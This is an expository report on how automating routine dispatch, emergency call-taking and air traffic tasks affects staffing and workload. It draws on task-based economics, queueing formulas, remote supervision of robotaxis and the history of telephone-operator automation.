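# Automating routine dispatch and control work: effects on staffing, workload and job content

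## Dispatch and control jobs, and what it means to automate part of them

Dispatch and control work consists of taking in requests and reports from people elsewhere, deciding what each one needs, and directing vehicles, crews or aircraft in response. Emergency call-takers, truck dispatchers and air traffic controllers all do this work. Employers have used software for parts of these jobs for decades, and since about 2023 they have also used language models (AI systems that read and write ordinary language) for parts that used to require a person to listen or read. Automation may allow the same staff to handle more requests, or to handle them better, or it may leave a smaller staff with more work each.

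### Three shifts, task by task

Emergency call-takers work in emergency communications centres (PSAPs or ECCs in US documents), which answer calls for police, fire and ambulance services and send out crews. About 105,600 Americans held the job in 2025, often working shifts of 8 to 12 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Public Safety Telecommunicators*. In one shift, a call-taker might handle calls about a cardiac arrest, a burglar alarm, a noise complaint and a car the city has towed. For each call, they find out where the caller is and what has happened, decide how urgent it is, alert the right crew or office, and type up a record.

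O*NET, the US Labor Department's occupational database, scores the importance of these tasks out of 100. In its entry *Public Safety Telecommunicators*, giving medical instructions scores 99 and questioning callers 97. Looking up stolen vehicles and wanted persons scores 89, answering routine inquiries 87, and maintaining files such as staff rosters 80. The lower-scoring tasks are mostly predictable, in that they recur often, follow stated rules, and can be counted and timed in advance by a manager. Record-keeping, which scores 93, is harder to classify because it follows a set form but is part of every call, including the most serious ones.

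A freight dispatcher assigns loads to trucks and keeps them moving. Some of the work is predictable, such as preparing run schedules, receiving work orders and recording charges. Other tasks are unpredictable, such as arranging a repair when a load is stranded or placating a customer. In O*NET's *Dispatchers, Except Police, Fire, and Ambulance*, 69% of the workers surveyed reported dealing with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day. Freight brokers, who match shippers with trucking companies, do similar work but negotiate more, and negotiating transport is at the top of the task list in O*NET's *Cargo and Freight Agents*. The most important task may not take up most of the day, however. When the brokerage Spot (2020) asked its staff to describe their routine, one said that check calls to trucking companies about loads in progress dominated the morning.

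Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Air Traffic Controllers* explains that they may not work more than 10 straight hours in a shift. Checking flight plans, passing on runway information and transferring a departing flight to the next facility all follow procedure. Much of the work of building the duty roster, which is done away from the radar screen, does too. Rerouting several aircraft at once around a storm takes judgement. Trainees start by giving pilots basic flight data and airport information, then advance to positions with more responsibility, so some of the predictable work is also part of early training.

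None of these splits is exact. A call about a towed car can turn out to be about a stolen one, and a check call can uncover a breakdown. A type of task may be predictable overall even though individual cases are not, and dispatchers often can't tell whether a call is routine until they answer it.

### Why the predictable tasks go first

The standard account comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, in which the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. They called a task "routine" if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. To automate such a task, a programmer has to write down what the machine should do in every contingency, and nobody knows how to do that for much of what people do. They included telephone operators among their examples of workers whose functions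 computers had already partly taken over.

Their model puts the idea in one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labour are added together in the bracket, so one can replace the other unit for unit, and pay for routine work cannot stay above the cost of a computer that does the same work. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket, so each extra unit of computing makes an hour of judgement more productive. A fall in the price of computing therefore reduces demand for the routine part of a dispatcher's job and raises the value of the rest.

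Autor and colleagues found that US labour moved from routine to nonroutine tasks between 1960 and 1998, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. Almost half of the resulting shift in demand towards college-educated workers came from task changes within occupations whose names stayed the same. An employer can have the same number of dispatchers for years while their work changes.

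For a long time, though, much predictable dispatch work was safe from automation because the requests arrived in ordinary speech or prose. The rule for booking a pickup slot might be trivial, but only a person could work out that the caller wanted one. In 2003, Autor and colleagues noted that language programs failed on idioms and ungrammatical sentences, and that speech recognition could manage only rudimentary conversation.

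C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, already had a pricing engine that calculated quotes, but staff still had to read each customer's email and pass the quote along. One of its vice presidents said in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson leveraging AI tools to answer email requests for quotes* that this step "defied automation" before generative AI. The company received more than 11,000 such emails a day, and at the time of that article a language model was handling 2,000 of them, in a little over two minutes each. Container News' *C.H. Robinson automates full freight shipment lifecycle with generative AI* reports that a person took seven minutes on average to type one emailed load into the company's system. Twenty loads therefore took well over two hours, while the new system processed twenty in 90 seconds. The company next applied AI to telephone calls, and in September 2025 a single AI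 agent captured 318,000 tracking updates from one type of call (S&P Global, 2025). Spot's staff had spent their mornings phoning around for much the same information.

Language models can also help with work that requires judgement. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that a system which learns from examples can support one-off decisions that no rulebook covers, but is less trustworthy acting alone because it isn't bound by rules. They write that a tool has to be nearly flawless to replace a person, but not to advise one. This argument is persuasive for a cardiac arrest but much less so for a freight quote, where a mistake costs somebody a little money.

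### Augmentation, substitution and the freed hour

From here on, "augmentation" and "substitution" describe how automation affects staff. Augmentation means automation that lets existing workers do more or better work. Substitution means automation that does work an employer would otherwise have employed people to do, whether through layoffs, vacancies left open or hires never made.

Other writers use "augmentation" differently. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) uses it for a collaborative way of interacting with an AI model. A dispatcher could collaborate with a model this way all day in an office that has just halved its staff. Acemoglu and colleagues classify technologies by what they do to tasks and expertise. They imagine, for example, one tool that lets untrained people maintain aircraft by following instructions, and another that helps certified mechanics diagnose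 harder faults and fills in their paperwork. The economist Joshua Gans read their paper and complained, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, of still not knowing what "pro-worker AI" is. The complaint has some force for dispatch work, because the same software can lead to opposite results in two offices, depending on what management does with the time saved.

A simple identity makes this concrete:

Load per worker = volume × handling time ÷ staff hours

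Volume is the number of requests that reach staff, and handling time is the average staff time each one takes, including the paperwork afterwards. In an invented office, ten people work an eight-hour shift, which gives 80 staff hours. They handle 600 requests at an average of six minutes each, or 60 hours of work, so they are busy for three quarters of the shift. Software then takes over 200 three-minute requests. This removes 10 hours of work and leaves staff with 400 requests averaging seven and a half minutes.

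| What management does | Requests to staff | Minutes each | Staff hours | Load per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 600 | 6 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Relieves the staff | 400 | 7.5 | 80 | 0.63 |
| Serves more demand | 480 | 7.5 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Improves service with longer calls | 400 | 9 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Employs eight people | 400 | 7.5 | 64 | 0.78 |
| Employs seven people | 400 | 7.5 | 56 | 0.89 |

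In the seven-person office, the software took a third of the requests, but these were the short ones and made up only a sixth of the work. The staff cut of nearly a third was therefore larger than the reduction in work. The residual work, meaning the work automation leaves to people, is also harder on average in every version of the office. Even where the load stays at 0.75, the shift contains fewer easy calls to break up the difficult ones.

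Employers usually describe their own choice favorably. C.H. Robinson reports that its AI agents free employees for "more strategic supply-chain work". That may well be true of the employees who remain, but it doesn't show how many people the company would have employed without the agents.

*New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's account of automation's effect on a whole workforce as the sum of three effects. Displacement is the direct loss of work, as when software books a pickup that a person would otherwise be paid to book. The productivity effect can increase demand for labour, because cheaper or faster work can attract more of it, and some of the extra work needs people. Automation also creates new tasks, such as checking the software's transcripts or taking over calls it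 cannot complete. Whether employers want more or less labour overall depends on which effects are larger, and the answer need not be the same everywhere. A broker who quotes faster may win more freight, but making a city's emergency call centre more efficient does not increase the number of heart attacks it handles.

Which tasks disappear also matters. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two clerical jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mainly their simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their numbers nearly tripled, to 1.48 million, and their pay fell. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the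 number of people qualified for the remaining work, which shrinks when that work is harder and grows when it is easier.

Dispatch looks more like the accounting clerks, since software is taking the simple requests first. If the comparison holds, there will be fewer dispatchers, doing harder work for better pay. However, Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for accounting was limited, which is unrelated to scarce expertise. Local governments also employ 79% of US emergency call-takers, so a pay rise for harder work would first need approval in a local budget.

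### What to measure

Headcount enters the identity only through staff hours, which also depend on overtime. It can also fall substantially without dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 9,000 openings a year for emergency call-takers, or roughly one for every twelve posts, many of them to replace people who leave. The proportion is about the same for controllers and other dispatchers. If people left at that rate, an employer that stopped replacing them would lose more than a fifth of its staff in three years.

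Growth in headcount is not conclusive either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of air traffic controllers to rise by 2% by 2035, but it also expects NextGen, a satellite-based system that lets each controller handle more traffic, to limit demand for additional controllers. If the Bureau is right, employment will grow while automation substitutes for some controllers who would otherwise have been hired.

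Telling the outcomes apart takes several measures together:

- Positions authorised and positions filled. The first is what the employer has agreed to fund, the second is who is actually there. A cut in authorised posts can be substitution even if nobody leaves.
- Overtime. Three quarters of the non-emergency dispatchers in the O*NET survey, and about half of the emergency call-takers, reported typical weeks of more than 40 hours. An office can keep its headcount and still lighten the load by ending compulsory extra shifts.
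- Occupancy, the share of on-duty time that staff spend on live work. This is the load ratio from the table, with overtime hours counted in.
- Waiting time. Lower occupancy is no achievement if callers are giving up. How long they wait depends on how requests bunch together as well as on the average load.
- Turnover, which picks up strain that the clock misses, though slowly, and people quit for many other reasons.
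- Errors, such as a crew sent to the wrong address. Serious ones are rare, so a few quiet months prove little.

If automation added capacity, an operation would handle more work, or handle the same work faster or better, without raising overtime or occupancy. Busier shifts, harder calls or longer weeks would indicate a heavier burden per worker, whether or not the number of requests served had changed.

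These measures matter most where an employer has been short of people for years, because an assurance that nobody lost a job means very little there. Suppose a centre has 50 authorised posts but only 38 staff, and software takes over the work of six people. The centre could respond in any of three ways without laying anyone off. It could keep recruiting towards 50, decide that 44 posts are enough and cut six empty ones from the budget, or stop recruiting and let the staff fall to 30 as people leave. In the last case, each person would have more work than before the software arrived, because the remaining work would have kept 32 people busy at the old pace.

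Vacancies can also make automation seem to displace more workers than it does. If the centre could not have found recruits at the pay on offer, the software displaces no one, because it does work that would otherwise have gone undone or been done by tired staff on overtime. The effect on jobs therefore depends heavily on why the posts were empty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that state and local budgets may limit the hiring of emergency call-takers, and a post left empty for lack of money is much easier to abolish once software covers part of the work. Job advertisements and the number of funded posts before and after the software arrived are better evidence on this than a count of dismissals.

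## How many staff are still needed: demand, queues and supervision

Before buying any software, an employer can estimate how many staff it will still need. Dividing the remaining work by the length of a shift gives only a rough estimate. The volume of work may grow once it costs less to do. Requests also arrive in bunches, so an office with enough staff on average can still be short of them at busy times. Software that runs by itself for half an hour may then need two minutes of somebody's attention.

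### How much growth would keep everyone busy

Suppose automation removes a share s of the staff time that each unit of work takes, the unit being a call, a load of freight or a flight. The same staff can now get through 1/(1−s) times as many units. For all of them to stay as busy as before, volume has to grow by

1/(1−s) − 1

If s is 30%, the required growth is 1/0.7 − 1, or 43%. This is more than 30% because the software also speeds up the extra units. The required growth rises steeply as the software improves, from 11% for a saving of 10% to 100% for a saving of 50% and 233% for a saving of 70%.

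Growth also takes time. An office whose volume rises 2% a year would need 18 years to grow by 43%, and one growing at 10% a year would need almost four. An office that stopped hiring would lose 30% of its staff through ordinary turnover in about four years. A slow-growing office could therefore shrink long before growth offsets the labour saved, unless the automation itself brings in more work.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, models how output per worker affects employment. Labour is the only cost in the model, and competition pushes the price of a good down to w/A, where w is the wage and A is output per worker. Employment is D(p)/A, where D(p) is the quantity people buy at price p. When A rises by 1%, each unit needs 1% less labour, but the price also falls by 1%. Sales then rise by ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, so employment changes by about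 ε − 1 percent. It grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if ε is below 1.

Cotton is Bessen's clearest case. Output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills kept hiring. Bessen explains the surge by the different values people place on different uses of cloth, such as a first set of clothes and curtains. While cloth is expensive, a price cut makes many new uses worthwhile. Once it is cheap, people already have most of the cloth they want, and further price cuts increase sales only a little. He puts the elasticity of demand for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Employment in all three industries rose for decades and then fell.

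Bessen calls these estimates very rough. They come from three manufacturing industries, and a smooth curve fitted to a century of steadily moving figures tends to fit well even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The general logic seems sound to the extent that labour is a large part of the price, but office labour often isn't in dispatch. Most of what a shipper pays for a load goes on the truck, the fuel and the driver. Suppose that office staff account for 10% of the price and software saves 30% of their time. The price can then fall by only 3%, and that cut would have to attract 43% more freight to keep the office fully employed. That requires an elasticity of about 12, nearly twice the highest figure in Bessen's table. If office staff made up half the price, an elasticity of 2.2 would be enough.

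An individual broker that takes freight from its competitors may keep its own dispatchers employed while dispatchers elsewhere lose their jobs. The gains can also go to different workers in the same company. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) considers a firm that replaces support agents with a chatbot and cuts the price of its main product. The extra sales may somewhat raise the firm's demand for workers of all kinds but do little to increase the number of support agents.

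Bessen also restricts the argument to partial automation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operators, largely to automation. Where machines took over only some of the tasks, higher demand still created work for people. But if software handles a pickup booking from the first email to the confirmed slot, more bookings add no work for staff. The elasticity of demand therefore affects staffing only through the tasks that people still do.

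The number of posts at a tax-funded emergency communications centre depends on what the local council will fund and on rules about minimum cover, such as a requirement that two people always be on duty. Price has no effect, because callers pay nothing before or after automation. *Telephone Call Centers*, a research review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, reports that in the wider industry senior management usually picks a service level and the centre's managers then have to defend the budget for it. If software reaches the same service level with fewer people, managers will find the old budget harder to defend.

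(Waiting is a sort of price, though. People who gave up on a non-emergency line when it took twenty minutes may start calling again when it takes one. A centre that has been short of staff for years could have a lot of this hidden demand, and it would use up some of the time saved. But a city has only so many noisy parties and lost dogs.)

### Why 40% fewer calls does not mean 40% fewer staff

When demand is fixed, the number of staff an office needs depends on how long callers can be kept waiting. The usual starting point is the offered load, which is arrivals per hour multiplied by handling time in hours. It gives the average number of staff busy at any moment. An office needs more staff than that because calls arrive at irregular intervals.

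The standard formula for how many more is Erlang C, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. For an offered load R and N staff, the probability that a caller has to wait is

C = B ÷ (A + B)

where A is the sum of R^m/m! for m from 0 to N−1, and B is (R^N/N!) × N/(N−R). The average wait, counting callers who get through at once, is

C × handling time ÷ (N − R)

The important part is N − R, the number of staff beyond the bare load. As it approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

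An invented centre receives 100 calls an hour. Sixty are routine and take 2 minutes each, and 40 are hard and take 6 minutes each. The work totals 120 + 240 = 360 minutes per hour, an offered load of 6.0. With nine staff, the formula gives an average wait of about 14 seconds.

The centre then introduces call diversion, which sends some callers to an automated agent, text link or web form instead of a call-taker. AI takes 40 of the routine calls. Staff get the other 20 routine calls and all 40 hard ones, which makes 40 + 240 = 280 minutes of work. Calls to staff fall by 40%, but the offered load falls by only 22%, to 4.67, because the AI takes only short, routine calls. Average handling time rises from 3.6 to 4.7 minutes.

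| Staff on duty | Occupancy | Average wait | Callers waiting over a minute | Minutes per hour each worker spends on hard calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, before the AI | 67% | 14 seconds | 9% | 27 |
| 9, after | 52% | 4 seconds | 2% | 27 |
| 8, after | 58% | 10 seconds | 6% | 30 |
| 7, after | 67% | 30 seconds | 15% | 34 |
| 6, after | 78% | 100 seconds | 36% | 40 |
| 5, after | 93% | almost 12 minutes | 78% | 48 |

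The centre can cut only one of its nine posts without increasing its old waiting time. Cutting staff in proportion to the fall in calls, from nine to five, would cause the service to collapse. Even cutting in proportion to the fall in load, from nine to seven, would double the wait.

Seven staff after the change have the same occupancy as nine had before it, but a smaller group is less likely to have somebody free. A quarter of callers now have to wait, compared with a fifth before. Those who wait also wait longer, two minutes on average instead of 72 seconds, because the calls ahead of them are longer. Gans and colleagues mention that automated phone menus change the average length of the remaining calls as well as their number. A planner who updates the call count but not the handling time will badly underestimate the staff required.

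Real calls don't fit most of the assumptions behind the Erlang C formula. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady rate, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few very long ones. It also assumes that nobody gets a busy signal, hangs up while waiting or calls back.

The assumption about handling times matters little here, because eight staff with the AI would still give a shorter wait than the original nine without it, while seven would give a longer one. Gans and colleagues give a rough correction for small, busy offices, which multiplies the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their mean. If every routine call lasted exactly 2 minutes and every hard one exactly 6, the wait would be about 9 seconds with the original nine staff, 6 seconds with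 eight and the AI, and 17 seconds with seven and the AI. If each type of call instead varied exponentially around its own average, the three waits would be 18, 12 and 35 seconds.

Abandoned calls matter more, because hardly anybody would hold for 12 minutes on a line about towed cars. In a centre with five staff, callers would hang up, and many would then redial. The queue would be shorter than the formula predicts, but the service would still be terrible. Calls also arrive in bunches, which makes waits longer. One motorway crash can produce dozens of calls in a few minutes, and waits at those times will be far longer than the table suggests, whatever the staffing.

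If the AI passes a quarter of its 40 calls back to staff, at the usual 2 minutes each, the load rises to 5.0 and the wait with eight people returns to 14 seconds. The centre still saves its one post, but it has no margin left. Having someone read each AI transcript for 30 seconds adds the same 20 minutes of work an hour, although staff can leave transcripts, unlike calls, for a quiet spell.

### Size, nights and the easy calls

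A shortcut called square-root staffing makes it easier to see why the saving was so small. It sets

N = R + β√R

where β is a number that the centre chooses according to how rarely it wants callers to wait. The square root appears because, when calls arrive at random, the number of busy staff fluctuates around R by roughly √R. The rule is very old. Gans and colleagues trace it to the Copenhagen Telephone Company, which was using a version of it by 1913.

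Nine staff for a load of 6.0 corresponds to a β of 1.22. Keeping that β with a load of 4.67 gives 7.3 people, which rounds up to eight, a saving of one post in nine. In a centre ten times as large, with 1,000 calls an hour and AI taking 400, the rule gives 70 staff before and 56 after, a saving of one in five. The same software, diverting the same share of calls, therefore saves almost twice as large a share of posts in the larger centre. For the same reason, large commercial operations can keep their staff much busier than small ones can. In one example from Gans and colleagues, a US health insurer with twelve call centres kept its staff busy 91% of the time, with an average wait of 31 seconds.

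The effect of size can make automation look better than it is. Three separate nine-person centres employ 27 people per shift. If they merged, they would need 24 under the square-root rule, even without any AI. An authority that merges its centres and buys software in the same year may well credit the software with all the savings.

Small centres also need a minimum number of staff at night, however few calls they get. Suppose the invented centre gets only 10 calls an hour in the small hours, in the same mix, and keeps two people on duty. The average wait is 21 seconds. If AI takes four of those calls, the wait falls to 16 seconds. One person could handle the remaining work and be busy less than half the time, but the centre would still need two. With only one on duty, callers would wait four minutes on average, and if two people had heart attacks at once, one of them would get no answer.

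Planners convert posts into employees by multiplying by an availability factor, the number of employees needed to keep one post filled after allowing for leave, training and other duties. A post that is open around the clock must be staffed for 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or 5.25 if a fifth of their paid time goes on leave and training. If the invented centre has nine posts for twelve busy hours and two for the other twelve, it needs about 29 employees. With the AI handling 40% of the calls, it needs eight posts in the busy hours and two in the others, or about 26 employees, a reduction of 9%.

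This is good news for anyone worried about mass layoffs of call-takers, but less good for those who stay. With eight staff, each person is busy for 35 minutes of the hour, down from 40, but spends 30 of those minutes on hard calls, up from 27. Two thirds of the calls are now hard, compared with 40% before the AI, so a call-taker who has just talked a stranger through CPR is less likely to get an easy call next, such as one about a towed car. The chance that three calls in a row are all hard rises from about 6% to 30%.

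Occupancy doesn't capture this, and by that measure the eight remaining people have an easier job. Five more silent minutes an hour may be better rest than five minutes of parking complaints, or waiting in silence for the next emergency may be worse. The formula measures only how long people are idle or working. It does show that each further staff cut reduces idle time and gives each remaining person more hard calls. With six staff, the load of hard calls per person is 50% higher than before the software.

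Simple calls also give new staff a place to start. Gans and colleagues describe centres that route these calls to newer or part-time staff and let them add skills over time, partly in the hope of reducing burnout and turnover. When they wrote, turnover exceeded 50% a year in many commercial call centres. A centre whose AI takes the simple calls has to start its trainees on other work.

### One person supervising many machines

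Once software does the routine work, somebody has to step in when it gets stuck. Research on robots offers a formula for how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out:

Fan-out = (time a machine runs unaided ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

A machine's "neglect time" is how long it can run without the operator's attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If a machine runs for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it takes up 2 minutes in every 32, or a sixteenth of the operator's time. One operator can therefore handle at most 16 machines, a number called the "fan-out" (30/2 + 1 = 16).

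Sixteen machines per operator means an occupancy of 100%, and the queueing formulas show that no service can run at that level in practice. The operator can keep up only if the machines take turns, each stopping just as the operator finishes with the one before. If they stop at random, and run and repair times vary exponentially around the same averages, then on average a machine that needs 2 minutes of help waits more than 5 minutes to get it, and three of the sixteen are out of action. The operator is busy 86% of the time, and would be busier if fewer machines were waiting. With twelve machines the wait is under 3 minutes, and with eight it is a little over one.

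Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the intervention time in the fan-out formula. If stuck machines in the example wait an average of 3 minutes, the fan-out drops from 16 to 30/5 + 1 = 7. Machines wait because they are in a queue or because the operator, overloaded or bored, hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation where each operator supervised four armed drones. Including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed help. The cut was still 36% in a highly automated version where operators dealt only with exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell caution that even the revised formula gives an upper limit and doesn't predict how many machines a person can manage.

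They also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. That threshold comes from simulated vehicle control, so it may not carry over to dispatchers. If it does, the limit in the 30-and-2 example is twelve machines, and the invented call centre should have at least seven staff.

Both inputs to the formula are hard to know in advance. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots on a search task. They first estimated neglect time by leaving robots alone and timing them. These estimates were much too high, because real users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading into a dead end, or gave it several short instructions when they didn't trust it with a long one. Olsen and Wood also argue that intervention time should rise with the number of machines, because the operator spends longer checking which one needs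 help and remembering what it was doing. A vendor's demonstration with one machine and an attentive engineer will therefore tend to overstate fan-out, by overestimating neglect time and underestimating intervention time.

All of this still assumes that machines get stuck independently of one another. When they do, a few people can support a large fleet. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports an estimate by the researcher Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that each vehicle needs help for five minutes once in 397 hours of driving. By the fan-out formula, one person could then support nearly 4,800 vehicles.

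Keeping waits short takes many more operators if the vehicles stop together. Americans drive about 101 billion hours a year, so about 11.5 million vehicles are on the road at an average moment. If 1% of them stopped at once and all 19,072 operators were on duty, clearing the requests would take half an hour. In the smaller example, sixteen machines that all stop together keep one operator busy for 32 minutes, and the last machine waits 30 minutes for help. To reach every machine within 4 minutes, the employer would need six operators, five of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

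On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for police and firefighters. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

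A few more remote staff might not have been enough. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which a remote worker who sees one car at a time can't do. Missy Cummings, who had written the drone study, told Insurance Journal that the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

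Queueing theory can handle some bunching. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) work out staffing for a remote support centre where requests arrive in batches, and find that batches have a pronounced effect on performance. For example, if requests come ten at a time, the average load doesn't change, but the number of busy staff fluctuates about 2.3 times as widely, so the margin in the square-root rule has to grow by the same factor. For a load of 60 and the same β as before, the requirement rises from 70 people to 83. Daw and colleagues still find remote support far more efficient than putting a safety driver in each car. That seems right for ordinary days, which are what a company sees when it sets its staffing. A blackout produces a batch of several hundred requests, more than a company could sensibly employ staff to cover, so the cars have to be designed to cope,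 for example by pulling over safely without human help.

### When the tasks in a job depend on one another

The calculations so far subtract tasks from a job as if the rest of it stayed the same, but recent economic theory is mostly about why the rest changes.

Removing tasks from a job changes who can do it. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024), a lecture that preceded their paper, opens by comparing crossing guards and air traffic controllers, who both prevent collisions. The median crossing guard earned $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller $137,380. Many people can work as crossing guards after a little training, but very few can work as air traffic controllers.

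Across US occupations, Autor and Thompson found the same pattern as among the accounting and inventory clerks: losing simple tasks raised pay and cut employment, while losing expert tasks lowered pay and raised employment. An average across occupations can't show what will happen in one, but it suggests a possible problem for the invented call centre, which now needs eight people instead of nine, all of them good at hard calls. If the city won't pay more for them, it may fund eight posts but fill only six. Even with the software working as promised, callers would then wait 100 seconds.

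The time automation saves also depends on the order of tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps, where AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain without a person in between. It finds evidence that the steps AI carries out cluster together, and that jobs see less automation when the steps suited to AI are scattered among steps that aren't. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do four one-minute steps and a person needs a minute to check its work at each handover. The person saves three minutes if the four steps come in a row, because one check covers them all, but saves nothing if human steps separate them, because each then needs its own check. Booking a pickup is close to an unbroken chain, but the predictable parts of an emergency call, such as confirming an address or logging a time, are scattered through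 a conversation that a person has to conduct anyway. Adding up the predictable minutes in a call-taker's shift will therefore overstate s.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, go further and consider jobs in which a mistake in one task spoils the others. (This is Joshua Gans, the critic of the phrase "pro-worker AI", not the Gans who reviewed call centres.) The name comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the tasks. Suppose a call-taker gets the location, judges the urgency and keeps the record, each with a quality of 0.9. The result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. If software takes over the record at the same quality, and the call-taker uses the freed attention to raise the other two tasks to 0.95, the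 result improves to 0.81. But if the software keeps records at a quality of only 0.6, the result drops to 0.54, even with the other two tasks at 0.95.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude from this that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so an employer can't decide whether to automate each task separately. They also conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they still do become the bottleneck, and that the popular indices that score jobs by how many of their tasks AI could do will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another in this way.

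How far that helps dispatchers depends on which tasks the software takes. The O-ring model fits well when software transcribes an emergency call that a person is handling, but it doesn't fit when software takes over a call about a towed car, because how well that call is handled doesn't affect a cardiac arrest call on another line. For that kind of automation, the simple subtraction in the queueing example is closer to the truth. The O-ring model also assumes that workers can spend the freed time on their remaining tasks.

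If the invented centre kept all nine people, they could use some of the freed time to spend 7 minutes instead of 6 on each hard call, and callers would still wait only 10 seconds on average, less than before the AI. If the centre had already cut the ninth post, the same extra minute would raise the average wait to 26 seconds. The queueing formula can't distinguish between better care and a tired person working more slowly. It also can't predict the extra minute, because handling time is a fixed input that someone has to measure by timing calls.

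## Historical natural experiments: telephone operators, emergency call location and truck dispatch

Staffing formulas can show how much time automation saves, but not what an employer does with that time or what happens to people whose work disappears. There is some historical evidence on both, because many technologies reached some places or firms years before others. Economists call this a natural experiment. They compare places or firms that had the technology with similar ones that did not have it yet, and attribute the difference to the technology if nothing else seems to explain it. There have been natural experiments of this kind in telephone exchanges, emergency call centres and trucking firms.

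### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

In 1920, most Americans who picked up a telephone reached an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Roughly 2% of the country's working women were operators, and they made up around half the workforce of AT&T, the country's largest employer. Mechanical switching let subscribers dial local calls without an operator. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to complete the circuit.

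According to an economic history from the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, engineers had developed the first mechanical switches by the early 1890s, and one inventor, Strowger, offered his to AT&T's Bell System and got no reply. Bell managers valued the flexibility of human operators and saw dialling as work pushed onto the customer. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, the economists Feigenbaum and Gross add two reasons for AT&T's delay in automating. Nearly every other activity in the business had grown up around the operators, so AT&T had to adapt the company and the machines to each other before it could start. The machines also paid for themselves only in larger markets.

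Growth eventually strengthened the case for automating telephone switching. A network with N subscribers has N(N−1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. As cities grew, operators had to learn more of the switchboard, and more of them handled each call. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began recommending machines for large cities, where they expected to need up to 80% fewer operators. The last parts of the network switched to machines in 1978.

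This slow rollout made it possible to compare cities that had automated with cities that had not. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and over 26,000 newspaper pages to date each city's "cutover", the few minutes in which engineers disconnected the manual switchboards and connected the machines. Similar cities could change over years apart. In Massachusetts, Lawrence did so in December 1924 and Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, in March 1939. The main comparison covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had a cutover by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross used complete census records to compare employment changes in those 261 cities with changes in the rest, allowing for city size. They concentrated on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who held most of the operator jobs.

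After a cutover, the number of these young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Nearly 2% of all the jobs held by the group disappeared. Since as many as 40% of operators left each year, each lost job would have employed several women in turn over a decade.

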